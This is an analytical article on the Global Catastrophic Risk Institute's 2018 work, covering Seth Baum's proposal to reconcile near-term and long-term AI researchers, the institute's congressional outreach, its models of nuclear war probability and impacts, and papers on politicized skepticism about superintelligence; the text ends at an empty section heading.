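# The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute in 2018: AI governance research, nuclear war models and a funding appeal

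## GCRI and its case for ending the dispute over near-term and long-term AI

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) is a small nonprofit think tank in the United States that studies threats to human civilization and looks for practical ways to reduce them. Seth Baum and Tony Barrett founded it in 2011. In *Tony Barrett Moves to Senior Advisor*, Baum recalls that the idea came from a conversation they had at the 2010 meeting of the Society for Risk Analysis, the main professional body for risk researchers. In 2018 the leadership team was Baum as executive director, Barrett as director of research, and Robert de Neufville. The institute had no central office and ran that year on about $140,000 and the equivalent of one and a half full-time workers.

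A global catastrophic risk is the risk of an event that could severely harm or destroy human civilization worldwide. Baum (2015) explained that the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) uses the term for catastrophes that could do major permanent harm, which is close to what some other writers call existential risk. GCRI's *2018 Annual Report* (2018) lists work on AI, nuclear war and nanotechnology, on how the survivors of a catastrophe would fare, and on decisions that affect several risks, such as whether to deploy a technology that lowers one risk and raises another. GCRI usually uses risk and decision analysis, which means estimating the probability and severity of harms and using the estimates to compare possible actions. A donor choosing between work on nuclear war and work on asteroids needs such a comparison, even if the estimates are rough.

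Near-term AI is AI that already exists or that developers could build within a few years. Long-term AI is possible future AI that equals or exceeds human cognition. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI able to reason across many intellectual domains, and superintelligence means AI much smarter than humans.

### Presentists and futurists

Researchers who worry about the effects of AI have long disagreed over whether to focus on near-term or long-term AI. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, called the two sides presentists and futurists and urged them to reconcile. The paper appeared in the November 2018 issue of *AI & Society*, but a plain-language summary on Baum's website dates from May 2017, and Baum (2016) had already sketched the argument in a column for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*.

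Presentists claim that attention should go to existing and near-term AI, while futurists favor the radically transformative AI that may come later. Baum concedes that this is a generalization and that some experts accept both claims.

The futurist position has the longer history. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion", in which machines would improve themselves until they far surpassed human intelligence. When early forecasts of human-level machines failed, most researchers turned to systems for particular tasks, and many came to see work on human-level AI as bad for their reputations. Then deep learning made ambitious forecasts look more plausible, and in 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* led people to take them seriously. In the backlash that followed, Kate Crawford, a principal researcher at Microsoft, wrote in *The New York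 Times* in 2016 that fears about advanced AI distracted from the discrimination that existing algorithms already caused. The computer scientist Andrew Ng compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

Baum spends much of the paper on where these attitudes come from, which is probably its most useful part. Some futurists simply want to build a generally intelligent machine. Others start from ethics. They reason that if all human lives count equally, future lives count too, and there could be far more of those than there are people alive now. Anything that might change the course of civilization therefore matters more to them than almost everything else. AI itself is incidental to this group, which also worries about nuclear war and global warming. Baum finds it ironic that the belief in equality that makes people object to racial bias in criminal sentencing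 also leads these futurists to pass over it, since its effects may not last.

According to Baum, most presentist researchers work on near-term AI because their profession rewards it, not because they hold an ethical theory about time. Long-term AI falls outside normal science because it is speculative and nobody can test claims about it. The presentists who do care about social effects find a ready audience, because the public and political leaders also care mostly about the present.

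### A different dividing line

Baum argues against the dispute on practical grounds, without trying to settle which side is right. The dispute uses up effort, and people can start on activities that would improve both near-term and long-term AI without resolving it first.

Both the near-term and long-term factions include people who care about what AI does to society and people who care mainly about the AI itself. Baum proposes dividing people by this difference instead. *Intellectualists* think people should develop AI for its intellectual merit, while *societalists* think people should develop it for its effects on society. An engineer who improves image recognition for the pleasure of the problem and a theorist who dreams of AGI are both intellectualists, while a critic of biased sentencing software and a philosopher who fears extinction are both societalists. Societalists can still do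 first-rate computer science, as long as they do it to benefit society.

Baum's brief argument for societalism is that AI researchers are not above the law or morality and that everyone has a responsibility to help society. He grants in a footnote that not everybody accepts this and leaves a fuller defense for elsewhere. This is thin support for a claim on which the whole realignment depends. An intellectualist could reply that curiosity-driven science has often benefited society without being steered, and Baum offers no answer. Still, most people on either side of the original dispute over social impacts would accept the premise, and they would want to know whether there is enough for them to do together. Baum suggests three kinds of work.

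**Social norms.** The first is to make it normal for AI researchers to try to benefit society. Baum's example is Stuart Russell, who urged AI researchers to stop building "pure intelligence for its own sake" and to make concern for consequences part of how they define their work. Since most researchers work on near-term AI, Baum would begin with near-term issues such as discrimination, military robots and the safety of self-driving cars.

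Baum gives two ways this could help with superintelligence. First, norms can last, so a field that has learned to care about the effects of today's systems may still care when what is now long-term AI becomes its daily work. Second, people who start thinking about ethics may come to think about future generations, as a number of futurists once did. Baum supports the first idea by comparison with norms against slavery, racism and sexism, which have proved durable. These are all norms that survived, so they show that norms can last but give little indication of how likely that is. Presentists could fairly read the second idea as a plan to recruit them to the futurist side.

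**Technical research.** *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues, discusses how to avoid unintended harm from AI systems and frames the problems in terms of near-term AI. Amodei said in an interview that the problems also apply to long-term AI and that people from both factions had praised the paper. Baum's 2016 column illustrates the overlap. Society may want a drone that targets terrorists not to kill civilians, and it may one day want a superintelligence designed for the stock market not to attack people. In both cases, the engineer has to find out how to stop a machine from doing damage as it pursues its goal. A method that works on the drone may not work on the superintelligence, even though the two problems can be described in the same way.

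**Policy.** Work on near-term rules builds skills that governments will need later. Baum points to legal scholars who taught themselves some of the technical details of AI to write about robots and liability, and to fellowships that place scientists and engineers in government, such as those of the American Association for the Advancement of Science. High private salaries make such people hard to recruit, and stronger societalist norms would help with this. Some rules might also serve both time horizons directly. The legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses had proposed wording laws for new technologies in general terms so that they do not go out of date, and Baum imagines a rule telling developers to choose the design that is more beneficial to society. A rule that broad would still apply after almost any technical change, but a regulator enforcing it would have to decide what "beneficial" means,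 which would revive the old disagreement.

### What the two sides still compete for

Baum says the best opportunities are those where the two sides' interests align, since these require no compromise or sacrifice. The three kinds of work make a decent case that such opportunities exist, but they do not show that either side would make them its top priority.

Suppose a foundation has money for one more grant. A presentist wants to spend it on auditing sentencing software, and a futurist wants to spend it on controlling superintelligence. If both prefer a third project to their own, their dispute doesn't affect the decision. If the third project comes second on both lists, funding it is a compromise. Baum's description of the futurists suggests that the second case is common, because people who regard near-term problems as trivial next to the fate of civilization will fund near-term work only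 if it also helps a great deal with long-term problems. Baum also acknowledges that some technical research concerns only particular applications and will interest only one side.

A more hopeful reply is that total attention to AI can grow. Baum observes that both factions take AI seriously while most people give it little thought, so the factions can at least promote the subject together. In 2017 that was a reasonable hope. But Crawford's complaint was about how attention and money were divided, since warnings about superintelligence had drawn millions of dollars and many conferences while present harms continued. Baum offers no measurement of whether those warnings reduced concern about present harms. GCRI's own experience suggests that the way work is labeled affects at least its funding. According to its annual report, donors in the field almost always designate funds for specific risks,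 and GCRI had recently received money mainly for AI.

In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) described how each side could benefit from the other's work. They argued that people focused on the long term should study the short term, because research directions, policies and collaborations that begin now could shape what happens later, and that people focused on the short term could use the long-termists' forecasting and contingency work. The second argument is a valuable addition to Baum's case, which mostly explains how near-term work might serve long-term ends.

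In *Bridging the gap*, Stix and Maas asked for less agreement than Baum did. They borrowed from law the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people agree on a course of action without agreeing on why it is right. Scholars from both camps would cooperate on selected AI policy projects and keep their different outlooks. This seems easier to achieve than Baum's realignment, since nobody has to adopt a new identity. It also allows for the possibility that the camps share ground on only some issues, but it does not solve the problem of the last grant.

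These papers are not wholly independent endorsements of Baum's approach, because ÓhÉigeartaigh has served as a senior advisor to GCRI, and GCRI's January 2018 newsletter describes Maas as one of its people. The argument was still going in 2023, when the journal *AI and Ethics* published *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*.

### Whether there are two camps at all

A more basic objection concerns the map. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, argued that "near-term" and "long-term" run together four separate matters:

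- *capabilities*: whether to study current AI or much more advanced AI;
- *impacts*: whether to study immediate effects on society or effects far in the future;
- *certainty*: whether to work on well-understood problems or speculative ones;
- *extremity*: whether to consider harms of every size or give priority to the very largest.

Each is a matter of degree, and a person's position on one can differ from their position on another. Current systems might, for example, have long-term effects such as entrenching inequality for generations or changing what people expect of privacy. A field divided into two camps can easily miss these effects. Prunkl and Whittlestone placed much of their own research roughly in this area. They correctly classified Baum's definitions of the two factions as being about capabilities.

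Prunkl and Whittlestone also think the two-camp picture makes people misread each other. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni argued against Bostrom by citing a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon. Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe pointed out in reply that Bostrom's argument never depended on superhuman AI coming soon. The actual disagreement was about how important and feasible it is to work on the risk now. Prunkl and Whittlestone trace other such disputes to differences of value, such as whether we have special obligations to people alive today or whether the worst-off should come first, and to differences about fact, such as how fast AI will advance.

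This is in tension with Baum's advice that the factions argue less. Prunkl and Whittlestone wanted them to argue about the right things, and recommended that researchers state the assumptions behind their priorities. Baum's account of the factions' roots already identifies some of those assumptions. But if two people disagree because only one of them expects rapid progress, new evidence might change somebody's mind, and they would lose that chance by setting the dispute aside.

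*Medium-Term Artificial Intelligence and Society* (Baum 2020) sought common ground in another way. Its "medium-term AI hypothesis" is that there is an intermediate period in which AI and its social issues matter from both perspectives. Presumably, presentists' interest declines and futurists' interest rises as one looks further ahead. The hypothesis holds if the two overlap somewhere; otherwise the middle is a "dead zone", too obscure for presentists and too unimportant for futurists. The more today's techniques and issues persist until human-level AI arrives, the more likely the hypothesis is to hold, so a wait of 500 years would count against it.

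Baum found mixed support for the hypothesis. The strongest came from governance, because institutions last. The UN Security Council has kept the same five permanent members since 1945, and an AI body founded now could still be at work when human-level AI appears. Militaries also gave some support, since they plan over long periods (the US Air Force means to fly B-52H bombers from the 1960s into the 2050s) and have their own reasons to dislike unreliable machines. The prospects for cooperation between AI developers were unclear. For companies, the support depended largely on whether intermediate steps toward AGI would be profitable, which would strengthen the hypothesis and make AGI harder to govern. These findings concern what the two sides *ought* to find important. Baum wrote that what they actually find important matters more for bridging the divide, but did not survey them.

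The 2020 paper defines near-term AI by feasibility and long-term AI by capability, so one system could in principle be both. Baum (2026) writes that large language models, the systems behind AI chatbots, have since raised fears that an AI takeover may be imminent. Baum himself concludes that this is unlikely, with "some worrying uncertainty". Someone who fears takeover within a few years and someone who fears biased sentencing software are both worried about the near future. Their concerns differ in how certain and how extreme the harms are, which is much closer to Prunkl and Whittlestone's description than to Baum's original one.

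### The outreach to Congress

Baum advised starting policy work from the near-term issues that policymakers already cared about, and in early 2018 the security community in Washington cared about military AI. GCRI's February 2018 newsletter describes two invitation-only workshops there. Barrett attended one on AI held by the Center for a New American Security, a defense think tank. Baum spoke about AI at the other, a Federation of American Scientists workshop on strategic stability, meaning the conditions under which nuclear powers have little reason to attack each other.

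Direct contact with Congress became GCRI's largest outreach activity of the year. Its leaders had come to think that their influence on the risks depended more on getting people to act on existing research than on doing more of it. GCRI reported "numerous discussions with senior US congressional staff" and other policy insiders about AI and national security, and said it had helped other researchers on AI and catastrophic risk take part. It claimed a "tangible impact" on the policy conversation, mainly by raising concern about harmful unintended consequences of AI. That focus fits the reconciliation paper, since unintended harm is the problem Baum had identified as common to near-term and long-term AI.

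GCRI wrote in its annual report that it "participated in" the discussions. In a post on the EA Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do the most good with their money and careers, it wrote that it "led a major outreach initiative" to Congress. Both may be true, if GCRI organized some meetings and joined others. The annual report does not name any congressional office, staff member or bill, so it does not show who heard the advice or what they did with it.

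Government documents confirm that the subject was on Congress's agenda. In April 2018 the Congressional Research Service, which prepares analysis for members, published Hoadley and Lucas's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2018), a survey of military uses of AI from intelligence to command and control. Congressional staff could therefore consult their own analysts as well as GCRI. Congress then used the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2019 to create a commission on AI and national security. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (2020) quotes its mandate, which was to consider how to "advance the development" of AI for the country's security and defense needs. GCRI does not claim in its annual report that it helped create the commission, and the timing alone does not show that it did.

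Clearer public evidence dates from September 2020, when GCRI joined the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, and the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence, a research center at Berkeley, in sending the commission *Comments on the National Security Implications of Artificial Intelligence and Associated Technologies* (2020). The submission is good evidence that GCRI kept working on the issue. Because the commission had invited comments from the general public, it is only weak evidence of special access, and it does not show whether the conversations of 2018 changed anyone's mind.

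Baum has since come to doubt this approach. In July 2026 Baum wrote that risk and policy experts, Baum included, had mostly given politically neutral advice directly to government officials. This made policy better informed, but it excluded ordinary citizens and did nothing to build the political strength needed when officials go wrong. Baum does not name the 2018 outreach, but its private discussions with senior congressional staff closely fit the description. Baum now favors organizing citizens and cites climate policy in the 2010s as one precedent. On Baum's reading, climate advocates fell short with a narrow insider strategy and succeeded once they engaged the grassroots.

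## Modeling the probability and the harm of nuclear war

GCRI issued two working papers on nuclear war in 2018. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) shows how to calculate the total probability of such a war, and *A Model For The Impacts Of Nuclear War* (Baum and Barrett, 2018) does the same for the harm it would cause. Both papers give the structure of a calculation but leave most of the numbers for later.

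*Reflections on the Risk Analysis of Nuclear War* (Baum, 2018) explains why it is useful to quantify both the probability and the harm of nuclear war. People who favor rapid disarmament stress how terrible a nuclear war would be, while people who oppose it stress that nuclear deterrence makes major war rarer. Both could be right, and we still wouldn't know whether the world is safer with or without nuclear weapons. With made-up figures, if the weapons make major war ten times rarer but a hundred times deadlier, expected deaths rise tenfold. If they make it a hundred times rarer but ten times deadlier, expected deaths fall by a factor of ten.

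### Fourteen ways to start a war

Baum and colleagues reject 1 in 72 as the annual probability of nuclear war. That figure comes from counting one nuclear war, World War II, in 72 years. When Hiroshima and Nagasaki were bombed in 1945, only one country had nuclear weapons and it had no retaliation to fear, which cannot happen again in the same way. Several later incidents may have come close to becoming a second nuclear war. The count is also subject to a selection effect, because a large enough war would have left few people, or none, to look back. Those who can look back will tend to see a past without such a war, whatever the odds were.

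Baum and colleagues instead use a method from the engineer Martin Hellman's 2008 work, which splits the path to war into steps. Hellman considered crises like the Cuban missile crisis and estimated from history that events capable of starting one occur at a rate of 0.06 per year, and that a third of them become crises. The next two steps, from crisis to the first use of a nuclear weapon and from there to full-scale war, have never happened, so Hellman tried values from 10% to 50% for each. Multiplying the four numbers gives a probability of between 0.0002 and 0.005 per year, or between one war in 5,000 years and one in 200. The whole spread comes from the last two steps. Baum and colleagues think the range should have been wider, because Hellman based the estimate of the first step on only three events.

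Hellman covered one kind of war between two countries. The GCRI model is meant to cover every kind, and it begins with a sum:

*rate of nuclear war = (rate of threats × chance that a threat leads to a deliberate first strike) + (rate of false beliefs of attack × chance that a false belief leads to a launch)*

The first half covers six scenarios in which a state knows it is not under nuclear attack and decides to launch a nuclear strike anyway. The scenarios start with a conventional war that a nuclear-armed state fights directly, a proxy war, or a crisis without fighting. Each of these can escalate whether or not leaders intend it to.

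The second half covers inadvertent nuclear war, in which a state wrongly believes it is under nuclear attack and retaliates with nuclear weapons. Four of its eight scenarios start with a real nuclear explosion that is not an act of war: somebody sets off a state's weapon without authority, a terrorist group sets off one it has built, or a weapon explodes by accident at home or abroad. The other four start with a false alarm, caused by a military exercise, a nonmilitary event such as a scientific rocket launch, a human error in the warning system or a technical fault.

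"Inadvertent escalation" belongs to the first half, despite its similarity to the term "inadvertent nuclear war", in which the state that fires first mistakenly thinks it is retaliating. The political scientist Barry Posen gave a Cold War example of inadvertent escalation. NATO forces hunting submarines off northern Europe might have unintentionally threatened Soviet nuclear forces, and Moscow might have been tempted to use those forces before it lost them. Nobody would have wanted the escalation, but Moscow would have known that it was striking first.

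Deterrence should work best against the three scenarios in which leaders escalate on purpose. Baum and colleagues question how reliable deterrence is because the other eleven all involve some kind of mistake. The count alone is a weak reason for doubt, since it depends on how finely they divided the scenarios (they count accidents at home and abroad separately), and eleven unlikely scenarios can together be less probable than one likely one.

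The sum is more useful for showing a policy's trade-offs. Keeping missiles ready to launch at short notice may strengthen deterrence, which lowers the first half of the sum, but it also makes a launch in response to a false alarm easier, which raises the second half. Tension between states can raise all four terms. If a crisis doubled both the number of false alarms and the chance of acting on one, the risk from false alarms would quadruple.

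### The sixty incidents

Baum and colleagues compiled 60 historical incidents, including the Second World War, and sorted them by scenario to give later researchers a basis for estimates. They drew on histories, press reports and earlier surveys, such as those of the political scientist Scott Sagan and the Union of Concerned Scientists. They believed their collection was probably the largest of its kind. Of the 60 incidents, 29 fall under intentional escalation, 5 under inadvertent escalation and 26 under false belief. Two scenarios, inadvertent escalation of a proxy war and an accidental explosion on foreign soil, have no incidents.

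These counts are a poor guide to how often each kind of event occurs. The compilers thought they had probably found a large share of the conventional wars and of the incidents involving the United States, which is relatively open about its past, but a small share of those involving nuclear terrorism. The criteria for inclusion were also loose. The list includes the Islamic State's attempt to buy "red mercury", a supposed nuclear material that does not exist, and a 1946 crisis in Iran, although later research found no evidence that President Truman made the nuclear threat he claimed to have made. The list also contains a few errors. In one entry, Henry Kissinger sends President Johnson a memorandum that the reference list dates to October 1969, when Nixon was president. Other researchers have still found the collection useful. Rethink Priorities' *How likely is a nuclear exchange between the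 US and Russia* cites it for a 1960 incident in which a new American radar system reported the rising moon as a Soviet missile attack.

Even the well-known cases are hard to interpret. In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, the US Navy dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine, the B-59, to the surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. The crew had been out of contact with Moscow for two days and could not tell whether war had begun, and the captain ordered the torpedo made ready. By some accounts, the second captain, Vasili Arkhipov, then vetoed the launch. The submarine's communications officer later said that Arkhipov had helped calm the captain down but that they had never been close to firing on purpose. Sources also conflict on whether the crew was authorized to fire without orders.

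The facts of the false alarm of November 9, 1979, are clearer but hard to interpret. A technician at NORAD, the North American air defense command, loaded a training tape of an attack into a working computer, which then showed a major Soviet strike. Missile crews went on high alert and bombers prepared to take off. Radar and satellites showed nothing, and after six minutes officials ended the conference they had called to assess the threat. This was the second of three conferences in the American procedure of the time, and the third would have brought in the president. These facts are not enough to determine how likely the remaining steps were, or what would have happened if the same tape had been loaded during the Cuban crisis.

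This incident can be seen as a near miss or as a safeguard that worked. Experts disagree in much the same way about the incidents as a whole. A 2014 Chatham House report argued that many had come quite close to nuclear war, while the French analyst Bruno Tertrais argued in 2017 that none had since 1945. Baum and colleagues left others to judge how close each incident came to nuclear war, so they could not estimate the chance of escalation.

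### What the missing number does to the answer

An example with invented numbers shows how much the probability of nuclear war depends on the chance that an incident escalates. Suppose one threatening incident occurs per year on average, and each has a 0.5% chance of ending in nuclear war. The rate of war is then 0.005 per year. For a constant rate λ, the probability of at least one war in *t* years is 1 − e^(−λt), or about 0.5% for one year and 22% for fifty. In the table, only the chance of escalation changes.

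| Invented chance that an incident leads to war | Probability of war in one year | Probability of at least one war in 50 years | Probability of 70 years without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.05% | 2.5% | 97% |
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 22% | 70% |
| 5% | 4.9% | 92% | 3% |

The last column compares each figure with history. Seventy years without a nuclear war are strong evidence against the 5% figure but barely help to choose between the other two. Someone who initially thought 0.05% and 0.5% equally likely would now favor the lower one by about 58 to 42. Even the evidence against 5% is weaker for wars so large that no one would have survived to observe them. The gap between 2.5% and 22% leaves plenty of room to disagree about policy, and a longer list of incidents won't close it unless somebody can say how dangerous each one was.

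### From the explosion to human harm

In the second paper, Baum and Barrett start from five effects of a nuclear explosion: heat, blast, ionizing radiation, an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electrical equipment, and people's perception of the event. They then trace how each affects human lives. Much of the harm can happen in more than one way. For example, an attack could cut power to hospitals and water pumps by wrecking power stations or by sending a pulse through the grid. The model therefore reuses 15 modules, such as fire, food insecurity and healthcare disruption, in different branches.

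The heat branch leads to nuclear winter. If enough smoke from burning cities rises above the weather, it can stay there for years and block sunlight. The surface cools, rainfall drops and harvests shrink. People draw down food stocks and look for other food. Where that isn't enough, hunger makes them less able to work and more vulnerable to infectious disease, and law and order may break down. Baum thinks disease could be among the largest effects of a nuclear war. He cites the 1918 influenza, which killed many more people than the First World War and might have been milder without the war. GCRI later covered these dangers in *Public Health and Nuclear Winter*.

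Some of the links have opposite effects. Less farming lowers greenhouse gas emissions, but dimmer sunlight and less rain reduce solar and hydroelectric power, and people may burn more fossil fuel to replace that power. A diagram can show both effects without showing which is larger.

Baum (2018) told GCRI's newsletter readers that a major focus was secondary damage to infrastructure, the world economy and human psychology, which he thought people often overlooked. The economic part has held up well as a research priority. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US nonprofit, warns in *Global Nuclear Effects* (2025) that nuclear use in one country would probably set off cascading failures across the world economy, because trade, finance and supply chains are interconnected. Blouin, Jehn and Denkenberger (2024), in *Global Industrial Disruption Following Nuclear War*, estimated how far world industrial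 production would fall, which GCRI had not quantified.

The GCRI model gives no death toll or economic loss, partly because the two papers were not yet connected. Connecting them required a third component describing which countries fight, how many weapons they use and what they hit. That component was still unfinished when Baum wrote *Reflections*. Even a complete description of the war would leave large unknowns. For example, *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk* (2019), by James Scouras, says the effects of an electromagnetic pulse could range from minor electrical disturbances to the collapse of the whole grid.

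The severity of nuclear winter is also disputed. *Climate Impact of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange*, a 2018 study by Jon Reisner and colleagues, simulated the fires in detail and found that they produced about 3.7 billion kilograms of black carbon, the vast majority of which never rose above the altitudes where weather occurs. None of the simulations produced a nuclear winter. Other climate researchers project much more severe effects, and the recent overview *Nuclear war, nuclear winter and the food system* mainly supports their findings, describing abrupt cooling, with temperatures lowest two to three years after a war. NTI (2023) warned that the effects could reach over two billion people after a regional war and up to five billion after one between the United States and Russia. The arrow from fire to blocked sunlight in GCRI's diagram therefore covers outcomes ranging from a modest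 effect on the climate to a famine affecting billions.

### Were these the most detailed public models?

In its annual report, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) said it believed its nuclear war risk models were the most detailed ever made public. On a topic page, GCRI called them "the most sophisticated".

The first claim is plausible if it is about breadth. Baum's review of earlier work found only a handful of probability studies. Most covered one route to war, and the only one that tried to estimate the total probability was a purely theoretical exercise from 1989. But the claim is wrong about depth for at least some parts of the problem. Baum and colleagues say they give less detail on each scenario because they cover so many. In 2013, Barrett, Baum and Kelly Hostetler had traced a false alarm through each of the three conferences in the American chain of command, which the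 2018 model reduces to a single probability of launching.

Earlier researchers had also analyzed the effects of nuclear war. In 1979 the Office of Technology Assessment's *The Effects of Nuclear War* described for Congress the social and economic disruption as well as the blast and radiation. It used four attack scenarios, ranging from strikes on single cities to all-out war, and concluded that the effects nobody could calculate were at least as important as those that analysts tried to quantify. McKinzie, Cochran and colleagues (2001), working for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, used mapping software to simulate a US nuclear attack. GCRI contributed a fuller map of the neglected effects and their connections. The description "most sophisticated" is hard to defend because nobody had yet run GCRI's models with real inputs.

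### Whether the risk can usefully be quantified

A critic might say that a model with unknown inputs gives an unknown output, and that the diagrams only make the guesswork look scientific. The 2013 study is good evidence for this view. It covered inadvertent war between the United States and Russia, for which there was data on American false alarms from 1977 to 1983. Its estimates still ranged from 0.0002 to 0.07 per year (one war in 5,000 years to one in 14) under one set of assumptions, and from 0.00001 to 0.05 under another. If the better-documented scenarios are this uncertain, the total across all fourteen is unlikely to be much more precise.

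Baum accepts that quantifying the risk is difficult and may prove impossible, but thinks too little work has been done to conclude that it is impossible. He also argues that governments face the problem even if they avoid numbers, since setting an alert level means implicitly weighing deterrence against accidents. A model can help before anyone has reliable numbers to put in it. Breaking a path to war into steps shows several places to interrupt it, and trying a range of values shows which unknown most deserves study.

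This reply works better for some decisions than for others. Norway told Russia in advance about a scientific rocket it launched in 1995, but the message never reached the Russian radar operators, and Russian nuclear forces went on full alert. Making sure that such messages arrive reduces false alarms and does not obviously weaken deterrence, so one can recommend it without estimating a probability. Lowering alert levels or disarming, however, reduces one risk and may raise another. Baum uses these decisions to argue for quantification, but they are also the ones for which uncertainty this large is the biggest problem. In 2015, for example, he compared the risks of nuclear and conventional war and favored rapid disarmament, but in *Reflections* he wrote that he was no longer convinced the analysis was correct, partly because it had not considered the long-term future of civilization.

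GCRI's small budget does not fully explain its missing numbers, because better-resourced scientists have since run into the same difficulty. The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, followed a similar chain from detonation through fire and climate to society in *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025). They defined four scenarios, from a single warhead to 2,000, but left out radioactive fallout and did not work out what each scenario would do to people. They found that uncertainties compound along the chain and "fundamentally constrain" precise estimates, and that policymakers most need answers where the uncertainty is largest.

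Forecasters can estimate a probability without a full model. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) presents forecasting as a way to help understand and manage escalation. In March 2022, soon after Russia invaded Ukraine, de Neufville, who is also an experienced forecaster, gave a 4% chance that nuclear use would kill at least one person by July 1. A government can use a figure like that immediately, which it could not do with the GCRI model, but the figure is much harder to check. Nuclear use killed no one in that period, as one would expect 96% of the time if the forecast was right. Forecasters can build a track record on more frequent events, such as crises and military clashes, which a scenario model needs as inputs, so the two methods probably work best together.

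In *Reflections*, Baum extended GCRI's preference for outreach over further research to nuclear war. He saw "little reason" to keep producing risk analysis until policymakers took more interest in it, so GCRI's nuclear plans for 2019 centered on outreach. This approach depends on the existing analysis being good enough to promote, and Baum had just said he was no longer confident in his earlier answer on disarmament.

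### Catastrophes that leave survivors

*Long-term trajectories of human civilization*, another 2018 paper, which Baum wrote with Stuart Armstrong, Olle Häggström, Robin Hanson and others, examined the consideration that had unsettled his view of disarmament. Many people who care about future generations give priority to extinction because it ends everything that might have followed. That is reasonable if the survivors of a lesser catastrophe would rebuild, but if they never recovered, most of the same future would be lost. If a civilization-wrecking catastrophe with survivors were ten times as likely as extinction (again an invented figure), it would threaten the long-term future more than extinction does once the chance of permanent failure to recover exceeded one in ten. Nobody knows that chance, and GCRI described the paper as more of a research agenda than a set of conclusions. Even so,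 it gives a good reason not to dismiss nuclear war just because some people would probably survive it.

In *Uncertain human consequences in asteroid risk analysis and the global catastrophe threshold*, Baum took up the same issue for asteroids, a risk that scientists have studied at length. He found the human consequences highly uncertain, in large part because nobody knows how well survivors would manage afterwards. GCRI presented the paper as a critique of simplistic attempts to quantify catastrophes short of extinction. The threshold in the title is the point at which an impact becomes a global catastrophe. A single cutoff simplifies the calculation but leaves out whether people can still grow food, keep order and rebuild, which also affects how bad an impact turns out to be. A donor comparing asteroids with nuclear war would have to guess how well survivors would manage in both cases,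 and a wrong guess could change which risk looks worse.

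## Two papers on doubt and misinformation about superintelligence

In 2018, Baum also published two papers in the journal *Information* on how people might exploit disagreements about AI. *Superintelligence Skepticism as a Political Tool*, from August, examines whether companies and others might spread doubt about superintelligence for their own ends. *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation*, from September, surveys ways to stop false claims from spreading and to correct them afterwards.

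Baum said in the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's October newsletter that he saw many parallels between AI and global warming, since highly profitable industries drive much of the risk in both cases. Researchers had studied the global warming debate in great detail but had barely studied the AI debate.

### Honest doubt and politicized doubt

Baum distinguishes intellectual skepticism, which aims at a better understanding of the topic, from politicized skepticism, which people voice in public for some other purpose. In practice the two mix. An AI researcher who says superintelligence is impossible may sincerely believe it and also want to protect a grant. The label depends on the speaker's motives, which outsiders can seldom see.

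Baum focuses on risk–profit politicized skepticism, which is doubt about the dangers of a profitable product, a strategy the tobacco industry pioneered. Drawing on the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, Baum describes the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, which the industry formed in 1954 to promote scientists whose views might be useful to it. Its leader, C. C. Little, was a distinguished geneticist and former president of the University of Michigan who believed that cancer came from genetic weakness rather than smoking. Substantial evidence already linked tobacco to cancer, but it was less conclusive than today's. The industry only had to make the question look open, not prove that cigarettes were safe, and journalists helped by presenting it as a debate between two sides.

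If Little believed what he said, the tactic doesn't require dishonest scientists, because an industry can pay to publicize a sincere doubter's views. This matters for superintelligence, which has many sincere doubters.

Fossil fuel and chemical companies later used the same approach. Baum cites a 2017 study that found ExxonMobil expressed far more doubt about climate change in its newspaper advertisements and other public messages than in its internal documents and peer-reviewed papers. Such a gap is much better evidence of politicized doubt than the doubt alone. Money can also skew a debate without deception. The tuna industry once spent $25 million on advertisements criticizing research on mercury in tuna. Philippe Grandjean, one of the scientists it criticized, had received less than that in mercury research grants over his career.

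### What Baum found in 2018

Baum found no comparable campaign about superintelligence. The skeptics were not buying advertisements, and most of them did not attack the people they disagreed with. Oren Etzioni once quoted someone comparing Nick Bostrom to Donald Trump, but then apologized. Baum did see hints of politicization in three groups.

**Academics protecting their field.** AI researchers have reason to fear hype. After early promises went unmet, the critical Lighthill report of 1973 prompted the British Science Research Council to sharply cut its support for AI, and interest slumped again in the late 1980s. In 2018 the computer scientist Peter Bentley warned that large claims would bring investment and regulation, then disappointment and another "AI winter". Anyone who believes this has a reason to play down superintelligence, whether or not it is coming. Baum thought the motive was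 weaker during a boom, when AI researchers had no trouble finding work.

The psychologist and public intellectual Steven Pinker wrote in 2018 that he knew of no projects to build AGI and that the concept was "barely coherent". Baum had counted 45 such projects in a survey the year before, including one at Harvard, where Pinker taught. Baum suspected that Pinker was protecting a larger story about human progress, but admitted that nobody had documented Pinker's motives. Pinker was wrong about the projects, but that doesn't show that his skepticism was political.

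Eric Schmidt of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook had expressed skepticism about superintelligence. One observer suggested that Zuckerberg wanted people to think of software as "friendly and tame". Facebook was then under pressure over fake news and its influence on elections, so it had a reason to make computers seem less risky. Baum conceded that this might be conjecture.

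The survey of AGI projects also found that only two of the 45 dismissed concerns about the risks of AGI. This is limited reassurance, because a project that kept quiet about risk would not count as dismissive, and people who set out to build AGI are unlikely to doubt that it is possible. Baum himself cautioned that a company can contradict its technical staff, as ExxonMobil did. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute saw hints of politicized skepticism from AI companies, "but not to any significant extent".

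### Why the tactic might work

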